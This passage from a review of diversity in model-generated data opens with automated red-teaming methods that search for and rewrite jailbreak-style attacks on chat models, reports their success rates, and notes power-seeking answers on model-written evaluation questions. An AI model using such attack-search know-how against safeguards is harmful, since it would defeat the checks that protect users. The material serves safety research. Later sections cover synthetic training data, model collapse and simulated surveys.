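At each step, the system picks a stored attack and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's category and style. If the result is too similar to the original, the system discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the one drawn by the cell's current attack. The system keeps whichever attack drew the more harmful answer in the cell.

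An effective attack can lead to others, but success in one combination doesn't let it fill the whole archive. The success rate therefore also measures how many combinations have a working attack. After 2,000 steps, it was about 92% in the archives for two of Meta's Llama chat models, so the searches had found a working attack for roughly 92 of the 100 combinations.

A full grid of attacks can still be repetitive. Samvelyan and colleagues used a similarity filter that discarded about a quarter of the rewritten attacks. When they turned it off, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a score for overlapping wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the filter, the system had placed nearly the same attack in many cells.

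*OpenRT* reports a very different result for Rainbow Teaming. It compared attacks written for different requests and found them virtually identical, with a diversity score below 0.001. Samvelyan and colleagues measured variety across a completed archive, so the two results may reflect different uses of the method. The difference is still a reason to measure how varied a system's attacks are in practice, rather than assume they are varied because the system was designed to make them so.

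*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training. It trains several generators and assigns each a different group of styles. The reward is the product of three numbers: the answer's harmfulness score, the probability that the answer belongs to the requested category, and the probability that the attack has the requested style. If these are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, the reward is only 0.17. A generator therefore gains little from eliciting a harmful answer with the wrong style of attack.

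Wang and colleagues report 19.33% better coverage than earlier methods, and a 22.13% improvement in a score that combines coverage with the strength of the attacks. Both gains are measured on a grid of categories that people designed. A weakness that doesn't fit those categories can go undetected even when every cell is full, and a judge that assigns an attack to the wrong category can make an empty cell look covered.

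Attacks from an archive or a trained generator are meant to cause failures, so they are not a random sample of what people will ask and don't support the 0.1% calculation for ordinary users. If a search is known to be good at finding failures, finding none is stronger evidence than finding none in the same number of untrained attempts, but there is no simple way to convert that result into a failure rate.

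### Do varied attacks make models safer?

Developers can use successful attacks to train the target to refuse. Varied attacks should help the refusals carry over to new attacks, and the DiveR-CT paper provides the most direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same target on attacks from generators trained in three ways, paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary instructions, then tested the copies on three separate sets of attacks. The copy trained on DiveR-CT's attacks was the most robust, followed by the copy trained on curiosity-driven attacks, and then the copy trained on attacks from the generator rewarded only for success.

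One would expect that order if variety helps. But variety may not explain the whole difference, because the sets of attacks may also have differed in difficulty or in how often the judge was wrong. The target was a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and current assistants have had far more safety training.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 2-chat 7B. They built 15 archives containing 1,500 attacks, fine-tuned the model to refuse the attacks in 12 of them, and tested it on the remaining three. The training cut the success rate of the 300 test attacks from 92% to 0.3% and hardly changed the model's scores on general knowledge and maths. It also cut the success rate of a different automated method from 14% to zero.

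A new Rainbow Teaming search against the fine-tuned model reached a success rate of 39%, down from 92% before fine-tuning. The model had become much safer, but the 0.3% success rate on the test archives greatly understated the failures that remained. Those archives came from searches against the old model, so they mostly contained attacks on weaknesses like those that fine-tuning had just corrected.

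This experiment also had no copy of the model trained on an equal number of repetitive attacks, so it shows that safety training on a varied archive works, but not how much of the benefit comes from variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer weaker evidence that variety matters. Their co-trained target had trouble with unfamiliar attacks, and they suggest this may be because it was trained on narrow ones.

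### Questions written by models

Developers also use models to write the fixed questions that measure a model's tendencies, such as whether it seeks power. Repetition causes a different problem here, because the result is usually an average over all the questions, so a question that appears ten times counts ten times as much as one that appears once.

Some questions appear ten or more times in a set of about 24,500 multiple-choice questions that Anthropic published in 2022. People wrote roughly a third of the set and models wrote the rest, so the two sources can be compared on the same topics. On the questions about seeking power, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer 25% of the time when people had written the question and 88% when a model had. Across all 16 topics, the average difference was 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

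These gaps do not prove that the model-written questions were wrong. A language model grader gave them a higher average score than the human-written ones, 8.1 against 7.2 out of 10. Besides repetition, formatting faults and some reversed answer keys in the model-written set could have caused the gaps. But the two sets clearly covered different material. On the power-seeking questions, a simple classifier using their embeddings could tell the two apart 99% of the time.

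Newer models, instructed to cover the subjects found in the human questions, wrote a replacement set. The classifier's accuracy on the power-seeking questions then fell to 70%, and the average difference in answers shrank to two or three percentage points. The newer models closed the gap this far only after someone identified the missing subjects and asked for them.

A set that matched the human questions could still miss important subjects, because people leave subjects out too. The final version of the replacement set therefore dropped those instructions. To reduce repetition, the model wrote 40 questions at a time, so it could take earlier ones into account, and each batch had a randomly chosen instruction about how to frame the questions. Compared with equally large samples of the original model-written questions, the new ones were spread about 3% more widely on average, but about 1%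 less evenly.

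## What happens when models are trained on repetitive synthetic data?

Repetitive synthetic data can cause two problems. First, a single dataset may be too narrow, so the model trained on it (the student) sees too few of the cases it will meet in use. This can happen the first time a developer uses the model that writes the data (the generator). Second, losses in diversity can build up if developers repeatedly train a model on synthetic data and then use that model to write the next dataset.

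Suppose a bank wants to train a model to answer customers' messages, and 2% of real messages concern the account of someone who has died, but only 0.1% of the generator's messages do. On average, 1,000 real messages would include 20 of these cases, while 1,000 synthetic messages would include one. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the synthetic dataset would include none.

Generating 20,000 messages would bring the expected number back up to 20, but those 20 would still make up only 0.1% of the data. The bank might also not notice the gap, because a student that mishandled every message about a death would lose only two percentage points on a test of real messages and 0.1 points on a test written by the same generator.

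### Do base models write better training data?

If variety matters most, base models should generate better synthetic data than assistants. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *EPSVEC*, which introduces a method for imitating private text without revealing any single record. The method takes the average difference between a model's internal activity on real and synthetic texts, adds noise to protect individual records, and adds the result to the model's activity as it writes. This makes the output more like the real texts.

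They used the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write 2,000 texts imitating each of four collections. They then trained a small classifier on the synthetic texts and tested it on real ones. They also calculated MAUVE, a score out of 100 for how closely the synthetic texts as a whole match the real ones.

| Texts, and what the classifier predicts | MAUVE, assistant | MAUVE, base | Accuracy, assistant | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, real data |
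|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 8.4 | 72.3 | 86.9% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Yelp business reviews, positive or negative | 12.8 | 62.9 | 75.8% | 83.8% | 93.6% |
| Biology abstracts, field of research | 35.8 | 62.2 | 86.4% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Reviews of research papers, accept or reject | 11.9 | 33.0 | 67.6% | 66.4% | 73.2% |

The base model's texts were much closer to the real ones in all four collections, but classifiers trained on them were more accurate only for Yelp. For the other three, they were 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate. These small gaps also depend on the set-up. When the researchers left out the added activity and put only two example reviews in the prompt, the classifier trained on the base model's film reviews was more accurate, at 86.3% against 84.4%.

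The film reviews may explain why closer imitation helped so little. A classifier trained on real reviews sorted the assistant's reviews almost perfectly because they were plainly positive or negative, while people often mix praise and complaint. Clear-cut examples may be enough to teach the two labels. They would teach a student model less about mixed reviews, but average accuracy could hide that weakness if most test reviews are easy.

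### Changing only the range

MAUVE is low when texts are unrealistic and also when they are realistic but repetitive. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, measure these faults separately by comparing the embeddings of a synthetic dataset with those of a reference dataset. Let N be the average distance from a synthetic text to the nearest reference text. Let W be the average distance when the synthetic texts have to be matched to all the reference texts in equal shares, in whatever way keeps the total distance smallest. If κ is the average distance between two random reference texts, then

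fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

Suppose half of the reference texts are maths problems about money and half are about speed. The distance between a money problem and a speed problem is d, and the distance between two problems of the same kind is 0. A synthetic dataset contains only the money problems. Every synthetic problem has an exact match in the reference texts, so N is 0 and fidelity is 1. But calculating W requires matching half of the synthetic problems to speed problems, so W is d/2. Two random reference problems also differ by d/2 on average, which makes diversity exp(−1), or 0.37. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds would score 1 on both measures.

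The researchers then varied the diversity of a synthetic dataset while keeping its size almost constant. They used between 0.1% and 10% of the roughly 7,400 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, as seeds. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote variations on each seed, from 999 per seed for the narrowest dataset to 9 per seed for the broadest, and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the Llama 3.2 1B base model on each of the seven datasets and tested it on unseen GSM8K problems.

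The copies trained on more seeds were more accurate. Across the seven datasets, diversity and accuracy had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. The same models wrote all the datasets, so neither size nor the choice of generator can explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence that a narrow range of training data harms a student model.

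The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any quantity that rises steadily with the number of seeds would also correlate closely with accuracy. The datasets also covered an extreme range, from about seven seeds to about 740. Because they included their seeds, the share of human-written problems rose from 0.1% to 10%, which might have improved accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on one variation of every training problem, without the originals, produced a better model than training on the originals.

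Diversity in this experiment means coverage of the subjects in GSM8K, which are also the subjects of the test. The result therefore doesn't show that other kinds of diversity would help.

### When more variety does not help

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, found a case in which it didn't. They made synthetic datasets at seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. They varied the diversity of the questions by replacing some with paraphrases of others, and that of the stories by changing the number of topics. They then fine-tuned three models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted real answers and endings.

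Models trained on more varied datasets generally did better on both tasks. Although the generated stories had more distinct five-word sequences than real stories do, models trained on them did worse than models trained on real stories. The generated stories also differed greatly from the real ones in other ways, including length, and tended to differ more as diversity increased. The generator was therefore adding variety partly by writing stories unlike those in the test.

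Predicting real text is a strict test, since a student model can lose accuracy by adopting a different style even if its own stories are good. The result still shows that variety can reduce the match with the target. In a further test on the question-answering task, the smallest model also did worse as the data became more varied, but the researchers attributed this to its difficulty with long texts.

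The kind of variety also matters. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which studies classifiers that identify what a person in a dialogue wants, reports that varied style helped both models tested, while varied topics gave one a small gain and the other none. The proposed explanation is that a classifier can mistake style for meaning. For example, if all the synthetic complaints are formal and all the cancellations are curt, it may learn to sort messages by tone, and adding new topics in the same two tones would not correct this.

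*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) studies languages with little available text. Adjusting the internal activity of the model generating the data usually improved the student models trained on it, and often made the data more varied. But when the prompt already contained examples, variety increased less and sometimes fell, so greater diversity can't be the only reason the method worked.

### Does a student inherit a narrow range?

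A student model's answers can become more or less varied, depending on its training data. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on a deliberately varied dataset of everyday sentences. For Qwen 2.5 models, a score for variety in meaning rose from 16.3 to 33.7, and an overall score that also measures quality rose by 5.4. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B already had a variety score of 35.1, but only because many of its answers were poor. Training raised its overall score from 16.1 to 44.7 without much loss of variety.

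Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether training a student model on data from several generators keeps its outputs from becoming less diverse. They took about 15,000 instructions with human-written answers and made two new versions of the dataset, one with answers from Llama 3.1 alone and the other with answers from Llama and three models of similar size from other developers. They then fine-tuned copies of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 on each set.

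To detect narrowing, the researchers measured how well the original Llama model could predict the copies' answers. They used perplexity, which is 1 when the model gives every token in an answer a probability of 100%, and 2 when it gives each token a probability of 50%.

| Who wrote the fine-tuning answers | Perplexity, Llama 8B | Perplexity, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
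| Llama alone | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on Llama's own answers made the copies more predictable, and using four sources reversed this. But moving from one source to four closed only about 9% of the gap between Llama's answers and human ones. Part of that gap may come from length, because the synthetic answers were on average three times as long as the human ones.

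A second test measured how well the models predicted human answers they had not seen. Copies trained on four sources did better than both the original Llama and copies trained on Llama alone.

The comparison changed whose answers the student learned from as well as the number of sources. With Llama as the only source, the student was learning from its own answers, while the four-source data included answers from other models. In another run, Schaffelder and Gatt trained the 70B model on answers from the 8B model alone, and perplexity rose from 1.20 to 1.27. A single source may therefore be less harmful if it isn't the student itself. A fairer test would include a single source from another developer.

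Using several generators improves coverage only if they have different gaps. If four generators each write about a customer's death in 0.1% of messages, a pooled dataset of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If one of the four writes about it in 2% of messages, the pooled share is about 0.6%, and that chance falls to 0.3%. Models from different developers often have the same most common answers, as the comparisons of metaphors and trees showed, so a developer should check the pooled data for gaps the generators share.

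### Rewriting real examples

A developer with real data can have a model rewrite each example instead of inventing new ones. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, do this to make data containing private details or abuse usable for training. The developer chooses a condition that every example must meet, such as containing no personal information, and a model rewrites each example to meet it while changing as little else as possible. Because each output comes from a different real example, an unusual case in the original data should have a counterpart in the new dataset.

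The usual alternative is to delete every document that a detector flags, which can remove whole types of content. In a test with more than 20,000 sentences, a commercial detector found 53% of the private details, while the rewriting model removed 99%. The model sometimes altered harmless numbers, but less often than the detector wrongly flagged them.

In a test of diversity, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cleaned up 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously offensive discussion board and wrote 100,000 short conversations from a prompt. The average overlap in two-word sequences between examples was 0.0037 in the original messages, 0.0038 in the cleaned-up messages and 0.012 in the prompted conversations. Embeddings of the prompted conversations formed several dense clusters that did not appear in the other two datasets.

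This is good evidence that rewriting preserves the range of a dataset, but the researchers did not train a student on the prompted conversations for comparison. A student trained on the rewritten messages answered 92% of questions about facts mentioned in the originals. The main drawbacks of rewriting are that it requires real data and, in the worst case, about a third as much computation as training a model on the dataset.

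### Drafting with a base model

When real examples are scarce, a developer can have a base model draft varied new ones and an assistant refine them. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) first shows a base model three examples, such as maths problems with solutions, and has the model continue with a new one, repeating this until there are enough drafts. An assistant then edits each draft separately. For maths problems, the assistant is told to correct errors, clear up ambiguities and match the style of the examples without changing the theme.

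Base models cover a wider range of topics. The researchers had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B write 500 posts for online discussion groups, choosing the group each time. The assistant covered 14 of the 20 groups and the base model covered 19. But a classifier trained on the base model's posts was no more accurate than one trained on the assistant's (29% against 30%), because many of the base model's posts were poor. When the assistant edited the base model's posts before training, accuracy rose to 49%.

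The experiments on maths problems come closest to separating the effect of variety from that of quality. In each one, the researchers fine-tuned the assistant version of Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 synthetic problems and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K. The model solved 21.8% of the test problems before fine-tuning. The table shows how similar the synthetic problems were to each other on average, and the model's accuracy after fine-tuning.

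| Who wrote the drafts | Who edited them | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama assistant | Nobody | 0.421 | 17.8% or 22.4% |
| Llama base model | Nobody | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Llama assistant | Llama assistant | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Llama base model | Llama assistant | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Llama assistant | GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Llama base model | GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

Editing hardly changed the similarity, so the variety of the final dataset depended on which model wrote the drafts. Drafts from the base model raised accuracy by 4.4 or 5.0 percentage points, depending on the editor. Using GPT-4o instead of Llama as the editor raised it by 5.4 or 6.0 points, depending on which model wrote the drafts. Quality therefore mattered at least as much as variety. A gap of five points on 500 problems could be partly chance, but the base model's drafts did better with both editors.

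The best-known result is a 101% improvement over the assistant's unedited data, from 17.8% to 35.8%. The paper also reports 22.4% for the same unedited data, which would make the improvement 60%.

The method did not always help. On a programming task, the base model copied phrases from the three examples, so its drafts were less varied than the assistant's. With Llama as the editor, the result was slightly worse than using the assistant alone. In spam detection, edited drafts from the 70B base model were more varied than the assistant's emails but produced a worse classifier.

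### Varied seeds and personas

Developers can also vary the prompt, for example by telling the generator to write as a different person each time. When Zhu, Asawa and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on maths problems, the average similarity fell from 0.427 to 0.308, close to the Llama base model's figure. But most of the new variety was in the background details of the stories, and the mathematics changed little. A student model that already handles unfamiliar names would gain little from this variety.

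Asking for many examples in a single response reduced the similarity among emails from 0.574 to 0.363, close to the base model's 0.350. As training data, however, the output of every prompting method did worse than base-model drafts edited by GPT-4o. A later section covers verbalized sampling, a prompting method that its developers also tested for generating synthetic training data.

Different seed examples can change the content itself. The bank could list the kinds of message it receives, set a number for each, and include a real message of the right kind in each prompt. If it asks for 20 messages about a customer's death, it should get roughly 20, even if the generator would rarely produce them otherwise. Synthetic data can be better than real data for rare categories that developers know about. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) reports that emotion classifiers trained on comments from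 several models performed about as well as those trained on human comments, and often better on the less common emotions.

Seeds drawn at random from real messages can include kinds of message that nobody would have thought to list, because a kind that makes up 2% of the messages should make up about 2% of the seeds. The number of seeds matters more than the number of variations on each. If 2% of messages concern a death, seven seeds have an 87% chance of including none of them, and writing 999 variations on each seed will not change that. With 740 seeds, the bank would expect about 15 to concern a death.

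### Training on a model's own output

Much of the early concern about synthetic data was about training over many rounds. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained one model on real data, then trained each later model only on the output of the one before. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed, which researchers call model collapse.

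Rare cases can disappear by chance alone when models are trained on each other's output. Suppose each model writes 1,000 examples to train the next, and every model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly. A case that the first model produces 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from the first dataset. Once absent, it can't return, because later models only reproduce what is in their training data. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 53% by the second dataset, 63% by the third and 84% by the tenth. A generator that also favours common cases would lose it sooner.

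However, developers seldom throw away their real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the real data and added each round of synthetic data to it. According to Zhu, Lin and colleagues, this avoided collapse both in theory and in experiments.

Keeping the real data prevents a rare case from disappearing, but the case can still become rarer. Suppose the bank starts with 1,000 real messages, including 20 about a death, and adds 1,000 synthetic messages in each of nine rounds. If every generator writes about deaths at one-twentieth of the rate in its training data, the final 10,000 messages will include about 23 about a death, and their share will have fallen from 2% to 0.23%. If each round's synthetic messages had replaced the earlier data instead, messages about deaths would almost certainly have vanished by the third round.

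Other researchers dispute that collapse is so easy to avoid. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, argues that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Later papers cite different figures for that share. Zhu, Lin and colleagues cite 1%, and *Context Collapse* cites 0.1%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. For some researchers, it means models get steadily worse until they are useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a student trained on 1,000 real and 9,000 synthetic messages could count as collapsed if it did significantly worse than one trained on 10,000 real messages. The bank may still prefer it to a student trained on the 1,000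 real messages alone.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested both comparisons on question answering. When they replaced 10% of the real examples with synthetic ones, the student models got worse. When they added synthetic examples to a fixed set of 2,204 real ones, the students generally improved, although one got worse once synthetic data made up about 80% of the total. On story completion, where the synthetic data matched the real data poorly, adding more synthetic data made the students worse.

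By 2026 researchers broadly agreed that repeated training on synthetic data alone ends in collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this inevitable and describes several studies in which real data reduced the problem. It is still unclear how much real data is enough. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that existing proofs of stability typically assume a simple type of model and a growing supply of real data. Web text may not provide that supply, because developers can't always tell which new pages people wrote.

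A rare category can also deteriorate while its share of the data holds steady. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on small sets that mixed new real images of clothing and accessories with the previous model's output. They added random noise to some of that output. By the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had blurred the typical bags and caused the classifier to label images of other items as bags.

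Nobody has shown the same effect in text, and the training sets had only 128 examples. If it occurs in text, the bank's synthetic data could contain the expected number of messages about deaths but few that resemble what bereaved customers write.

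## How far do simulated survey respondents fall short of human variety?

A simulated survey can be wrong about the average opinion, how widely opinions vary, how groups differ, and which opinions go together. Because these errors are largely separate, researchers have to check for each one against real answers. For example, a simulation can come close to the average on a question while missing most of the disagreement among respondents.

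### From a profile to an estimate

Silicon sampling usually starts with records of real people. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) wrote profiles of 2,012 people from the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each profile was based on 14 facts about the person, including age, job, education, religion and ethnicity.

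Lam and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that the year was 2020 and that a researcher had come to ask for its views, then gave it a profile and instructed it to answer as that person. The model answered each question by choosing a numbered option. They did this 30 times for every profile at a temperature of 1, then averaged the answers to each question to estimate the opinion of the whole population. If a set of profiles includes too many people of one kind, researchers can give their answers less weight, as in an ordinary poll.

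Simulated answers can vary between profiles and between repeated samples of the same profile. Real people who share an age, a job and a religion still disagree, and the simulation can reproduce that only if repeated answers to the same profile vary. A model with mode collapse will therefore tend to understate how much similar people disagree.

Researchers can put the questions in separate conversations or all together in one prompt. Of 75 preprints that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 66 used separate conversations. In their test, the single prompt matched the human data about as well as separate conversations did, and took 50 hours to run instead of 335. The figures below from their study are for separate conversations unless stated otherwise.

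### The favourable results

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2023. They gave GPT-3 the profiles of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, and had it choose a presidential candidate as each person would. According to the overview *AI-generated survey data*, the simulated and real votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 across three elections. The simulated respondents' characteristics and answers were also linked about as strongly as those in the human data.

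The correlation is tetrachoric, which means it treats each vote as the outcome of a hidden leaning and estimates how closely those leanings agree, not the share of votes that match. If the two candidates had equal support, a correlation of 0.90 would mean that about 86% of the votes matched, and 0.94 about 89%.

A US presidential vote is one of the easiest answers to predict, because most people vote for their own party. The result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about questions where a person's party doesn't predict their answer well.

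Park and colleagues (2024) gave the model much more information. They interviewed over 1,000 people and used the transcripts to build what other researchers call digital twins, simulated respondents that each represent a real person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that on the General Social Survey, a broad survey of American attitudes, these twins were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers.

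Measuring digital twins against people's consistency with their own answers is fair, because people don't always answer a question the same way twice. But the 85% is relative to that consistency, so the share of answers that match is lower. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, a twin at 85% of that level would match 68% of their answers. The twins' accuracy varied less between racial and ideological groups than the accuracy of simulations that used only demographic facts.

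The method requires a long interview with every person it simulates, so it can't replace a survey of people whom nobody has interviewed. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, also point out that Park and colleagues warned that their agents could predict individual answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes go together across the sample. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they represented.

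### Close averages, missing disagreement

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) were among the first to compare the spread of simulated answers with that of real ones, in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*. They had ChatGPT play real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES) and rate how they felt about various social groups. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the human averages, but its ratings varied less.

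They also ran regressions, which estimate how much an answer changes with one characteristic, such as age, while holding the others constant. The results often differed from those for the human data. Small changes to the prompt altered the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A political scientist studying whether older people feel more warmly towards a group could therefore have reached a different conclusion from the simulated data than from the human data, and a different one again by rerunning the simulation a few months later.

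ChatGPT has improved greatly since then, but its answers still vary less than people's. Lam and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's answers with those in the Singapore survey on 27 questions. Eight were about the effects of immigration, scored from 0 to 2, and 19 were about whether something is justifiable, scored from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The table shows five of the questions. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average.

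| Question | Average, people | Average, simulated | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.34 | 3.17 | 1.18 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Immigration gives the poor a better living | 1.48 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

The simulated averages differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.40 human standard deviations, a moderate error. The spread was much worse, as simulated answers varied less than human ones on all 27 questions and their standard deviation averaged 24% of the human one. Lam and colleagues sometimes call such percentages retained variance, but variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a question with 24% of the human standard deviation has only about 6% of the human variance.

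On eight questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. Seven of these were about wrongdoing, such as theft, bribery and political violence, and the model always answered "never justifiable". Most people in Singapore also condemn these things, but some condemn them less than absolutely, or not at all.

The simulation's errors in the average answer were separate from its errors in the spread of answers. On the question about homosexuality, it kept 70% of the human standard deviation, more than on any other question, but its average was about 1.7 points too high. On euthanasia, its average was close to the human average, but nearly two-thirds of the standard deviation was missing.

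Some of the variation in human answers is probably noise from people misreading questions or answering carelessly, and a good simulation need not reproduce it. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap between simulated and human variety on subjects like the death penalty, where people have long disagreed. Still, a fair target would be the variation that remains when the same people answer again.

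Simulated respondents can also fail to reproduce "don't know" answers. In a 2025 test by the survey company Verasight, about 3% of people answered "don't know" to political questions. Even the best model almost never did, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025).

### Groups that are too uniform and too far apart

A model that loses variety can understate disagreement within groups and exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. A model that always gives the most likely answer for each group would have everyone in the first group support the policy and everyone in the second oppose it, which would widen the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 100.

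| | Support in group A | Support in group B | Overall support | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Simulation | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The variances are calculated with support coded as 1 and opposition as 0. They add up to 0.25 in both rows, so a researcher who checked only the average and the overall spread would find nothing wrong. But group membership explains 4% of the variance among real people and all of it in the simulation.

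Always giving the most likely answer can also erase a difference between groups. If support were 70% in one group and 55% in the other, every simulated respondent in both groups would answer "support", and the 15-point gap would disappear. Real models don't always give the most likely answer, so the distortions are usually milder than this.

Both patterns appear in research by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Smith and five colleagues there compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (2026). They concluded that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (2026), adds that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic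 groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

The Pew Research Center does not use silicon sampling in its polls. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, cites ethical and scientific concerns. Pew says the method's problems include stereotyping groups and understating how much people disagree.

Verasight's 2025 test also found larger errors for demographic groups than the national figure would suggest. The average error for the main groups was about 8 percentage points. It was as high as 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of President Trump, and larger for some smaller groups. A small group contributes little to the national average, so a simulation can misrepresent it badly without changing that average much.

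### Knowing the country but not the person

A simulation may also describe a whole country reasonably well without distinguishing between the people in it. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 42 questions from the European Social Survey, on subjects such as trust, immigration and health, and 685 people from each of 30 countries. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered from profiles with up to 20 facts about each person.

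Wang then changed the profiles to find out which facts mattered. When the profiles gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated national averages were essentially uncorrelated with the real ones (typical correlation −0.03). Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further facts, such as education, income or political views, brought no consistent improvement.

Within each country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the individuals they represented. The pooled data were large enough to reveal a correlation as weak as 0.02. Telling the model to predict a person's answer, rather than to answer as that person, didn't help. Wang concludes that the country's name triggers a general assumption about its people, which the details of a profile don't change.

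Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, gave more accurate estimates of national averages than any version of the simulation and ranked the countries about as well.

The question format caused a separate error. Most prompts gave the answer scale as bare numbers, such as "0-10", and on some questions where a higher number meant less of something, the model ranked the countries backwards. Describing the ends of the scale in words fixed this. A researcher could easily mistake this error for wrong information in the model about the countries.

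These were small models from 2024, and all the profiles were in English and left out the names of national parties, which may have made individual answers harder to predict. Larger models may do better, but GPT-5.4 in the Singapore study matched the real person's answer only about 40% of the time, even with fairly detailed profiles.

### Answers that don't belong together

Suppose half of a population supports both higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half opposes both. If a simulation generated the two answers independently, it would match the real 50% support for each. But half of its respondents would hold combinations of views that nobody in the population holds, with a quarter wanting higher taxes without more spending and a quarter wanting more spending without higher taxes.

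Asking the questions in separate conversations encourages this, because a simulated person's earlier answers can't influence later ones, so only the profile can connect them.

In the Singapore study, the links between simulated respondents' answers were often wrong. Lam and colleagues measured each link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for answers that always go together. The correlation between the patterns of links in the simulated and human data was 0.28 for immigration questions and 0.57 for moral questions, rising to 0.42 and 0.69 when the model saw all the questions at once. For fresh samples drawn from the human data, the correlation was above 0.99.

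The simulation understated how strongly views on immigration go together but overstated the links between moral views, making simulated respondents more consistent on moral questions than real ones. With all the questions in one prompt, the link between views of casual sex and views of fornication was 0.88, compared with 0.40 among people.

Kumagae and Kaneko looked for the missing people directly. They took 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and ANES, and treated each person's full set of answers as a point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. For each real person, they found the nearest simulated person with the same demographic profile, then compared that distance with the distance to the nearest other real person:

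respondent coverage gap = 95th percentile of distances to the nearest simulated person / 95th percentile of distances to the nearest other real person

The 95th percentile focuses the measure on people whom the simulation represents poorly. A value of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another sample of real people would, and a higher value means it leaves people out.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | ANES |
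|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's answers adjusted to match people's | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Independent draws from people's answers to each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
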